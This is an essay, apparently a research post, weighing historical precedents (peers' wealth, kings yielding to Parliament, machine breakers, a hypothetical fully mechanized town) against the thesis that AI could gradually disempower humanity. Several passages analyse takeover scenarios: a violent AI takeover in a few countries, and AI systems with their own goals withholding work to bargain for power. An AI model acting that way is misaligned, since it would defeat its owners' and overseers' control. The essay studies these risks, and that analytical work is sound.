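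The aristocrats also helped set the terms of their own decline, since the House of Lords could block most laws until 1911. The industrialists who overtook them often wanted to join them by buying country houses and accepting titles, so they had a reason to leave the old families' property alone. It is hard to say whether AI systems would have any similar reason.

Barnett's moral argument depends on whether AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, which nobody knows. When the croppers lost their trade, other people at least got cheaper cloth. But if AI systems have no experiences, resources used for their purposes instead of people's would benefit no one.

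### How the peers stayed rich

Duvenaud, who uses the same aristocrats as a warning, told Wiblin that as far as he understood, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Historians can check this because English courts recorded the value of people's estates when they died. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) collects these records for hereditary peers, whose families had inherited seats in the House of Lords. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the average peer's wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million later.

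Duvenaud is right that the aristocrats became poorer, but he is probably wrong about when and why. *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023) finds that the decline started only after the First World War, a century after the Luddites. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet peers' wealth rose, even after inflation. They had probably moved much of their money into shares and other investments, so they did get a share of the new industrial wealth.

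Parliament then doubled the top rate of inheritance tax, from 20 to 40 percent, and the average estate of peers who inherited their titles from 1920 onwards was nearly £10 million smaller. The researchers suspect that some of this fall was tax avoidance, since money that a peer gave away or put in a trust doesn't appear in the records. The records also leave out much of the families' land, and the researchers found no entry for nearly a quarter of the peers. Even so, in most years the average peer was several times richer than the average member of the richest 1 percent. The share of Britain's wealth owned by the richest 1 percent also fell, from about 70 percent at the end of the nineteenth century to less than 20 percent by the early 1980s.

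The peers lost or hid this money because governments that answered to millions of voters decided to tax it, not because anyone took it by force. They lost political power partly because the country found other ways to do what they had done. In 1889 elected councils took over most of the work of running the counties from magistrates, many of whom were landowners. The Lords lost their veto in 1911, after the government threatened to create enough new peers to outvote them.

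This is a fairly clear case of relative disempowerment that lasted for generations without becoming absolute. It should reassure anyone who expects to own a lot of property under a government that enforces the law. It also shows that a large fortune can outlast the power that once came with it.

### Why kings gave way

Kings who kept their thrones seem closer to what Kulveit fears, since a British king still signs every law but has no say in what it contains. But a reader who replied to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings did not lose their power gradually at all. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. On this account, later British kings gave up the rest of their powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who refused. The AI equivalent would be a violent takeover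 in a few countries, after which the others surrendered.

In *Perfecting Parliament*, Congleton argues instead that authority passed from kings to parliaments through a long series of mostly peaceful and lawful reforms, and that civil wars tended to produce dictators such as Cromwell and Napoleon. Medieval kings summoned and dismissed parliaments as they liked, but they needed parliament's consent for new taxes. Congleton treats these powers as a sort of property that a king and a parliament could trade. He rejects the theory that fear of revolt brought about democracy, although the link between the Swing riots and the election of 1831 is evidence that this fear sometimes helped.

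The events of 1688 don't settle whether political influence depends on military strength. Greif and Rubin, in *Endogenous Political Legitimacy*, point out that Parliament had no army that year and could not credibly threaten to raise one, so it can't have won by its own military strength. But William of Orange brought an army from the Netherlands, so force still played a part. Greif and Rubin trace Parliament's influence back to the Tudors, who had a weak hereditary claim to the throne and, after breaking with the pope, relied on Parliament to legitimize their rule.

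Both accounts can be partly right. In both, kings lost power because they needed other people for taxes, soldiers and consent, and those people asked for something in return, not simply because nobody needed kings any more. This supports the dependence premise but gives little support to the idea that the owners of AI will end up as figureheads, because an owner whose AI systems supplied both money and force would have less need to bargain with anyone than any king had.

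The exception would be if the owner had to bargain with the AI systems themselves. Members of Parliament could trade taxes for power because they wanted power and could withhold the taxes. A power loom could not want or withhold anything, whereas AI systems with goals of their own might be able to do both. The kings' bargaining with Parliament would then be a much better precedent than the case of the croppers. But that would mean developers had failed to make AI do what its owners wanted, and gradual disempowerment is supposed to be possible even if they succeed.

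### Disputes that left a record

Machine breaking is also an unusual sample of how people respond to new technology. We remember it because it was violent and because the machines were adopted anyway, and both sides of the argument about AI use it without asking how typical it was. Transformer goes back to Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who unsuccessfully asked the ruler of Venice to act against the printing press in the early 1470s. It concludes that very few groups of workers have ever entirely blocked a technology in the long run. That is a demanding test, which the Wiltshire shearmen would fail even though they kept machines out of most workshops for years. Jedlička says his comparisons with the Luddites and the Swing rioters are only a guide to what might happen, but he too has picked people famous for resisting.

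Suppose that workers fight 100 machines and stop 50 of them. In most of these victories the employer quietly drops the idea, so only 5 are recorded. The defeats often end with troops and trials, so 25 of them are recorded. A historian would find 30 disputes and conclude that workers won one in six, when they had won half.

The error could also go the other way. Suppose another 400 groups lost their work to machines and never resisted, perhaps because they could see it was hopeless. Then people stopped only one machine in ten. Hand spinners left few records of resistance, which suggests that there were many such groups. Nobody has counted them, so we don't know how often resistance works.

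A better method is to start with the machines or the people they displaced, and then see who resisted. Caprettini and Voth did this for threshing machines. In their data, most parishes with a recorded machine had no riot, which tempers Jedlička's expectation of revolt. Someone could do the same for a whole period by tracing what happened in each district to each machine on a list of patents. The evidence about the weavers' pay is less open to this problem because it comes from wage figures for the trade rather than accounts of famous riots.

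### A town with no other work

We can test whether the comparison extends from one trade to humankind by imagining a town where every trade is mechanized in the same year. Machines could also do the mill managers' jobs. Nobody can move away, and no work comes in from outside.

Workers here would lose bargaining power, as the weavers did, but more severely. In the earlier example, a weaver could earn 10 shillings elsewhere, a machine could do his work for 16, and he got 13. In the town there are no other jobs, so his alternative is poor relief of perhaps 4 shillings, and his wage falls to 10. If the machine's cost falls to 3 shillings, no employer will pay him even as much as relief does, so he has no job.

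The weavers could at least have hurt their employers by all striking together, but in the town the mills would keep running even if everyone stopped work on the same day.

The cotton spinners kept some control by supervising other workers, but people could not do the same under gradual disempowerment, because AI could replace supervisors as easily as the people they supervise. A manager who refused to evict a family, or who quietly warned the town about the owners' plans, could lose her job the same day.

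It is also unclear who would buy what the mills made. Cotton manufacturers could impoverish their weavers and still sell cloth abroad, but the town has no such export market. If its people have no wages, the mills can sell only to the owners or to one another, unless somebody gives the townspeople money to spend. The owners would have some reason to support a payment to everyone, but they could instead use the mills to make things for themselves or to build more mills.

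Whether the owners stayed in control would depend a good deal on how many there were. Three families who knew each other well could agree on limits to what the machines decided, but if three hundred owners were competing, anyone who stopped to check the machines' decisions might make less money than a neighbour who didn't. After some years, the owners might be rich and have very little idea what their mills were for. Kulveit and colleagues describe roughly this outcome. It requires both fierce competition and machines that make choices, and the power loom brought only the competition.

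The history of Parliament may carry over better than the history of the workshops. Beliefs and campaigns, as well as the need for workers, shaped both the repeal of the old statutes and the factory laws. A town council could therefore decide to tax the mills and support everyone, even if the mills no longer needed anyone. But it would have to renew that decision every year, while relying on the mill owners for money and on constables, who might be machines, for enforcement.

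If the closed town's council banned a machine, nobody outside could undercut the ban, whereas Leicester's ban on machine spinning could not stop other counties from using the machine. Humankind as a whole also has no outside competitors, but it has nearly two hundred governments instead of one council.
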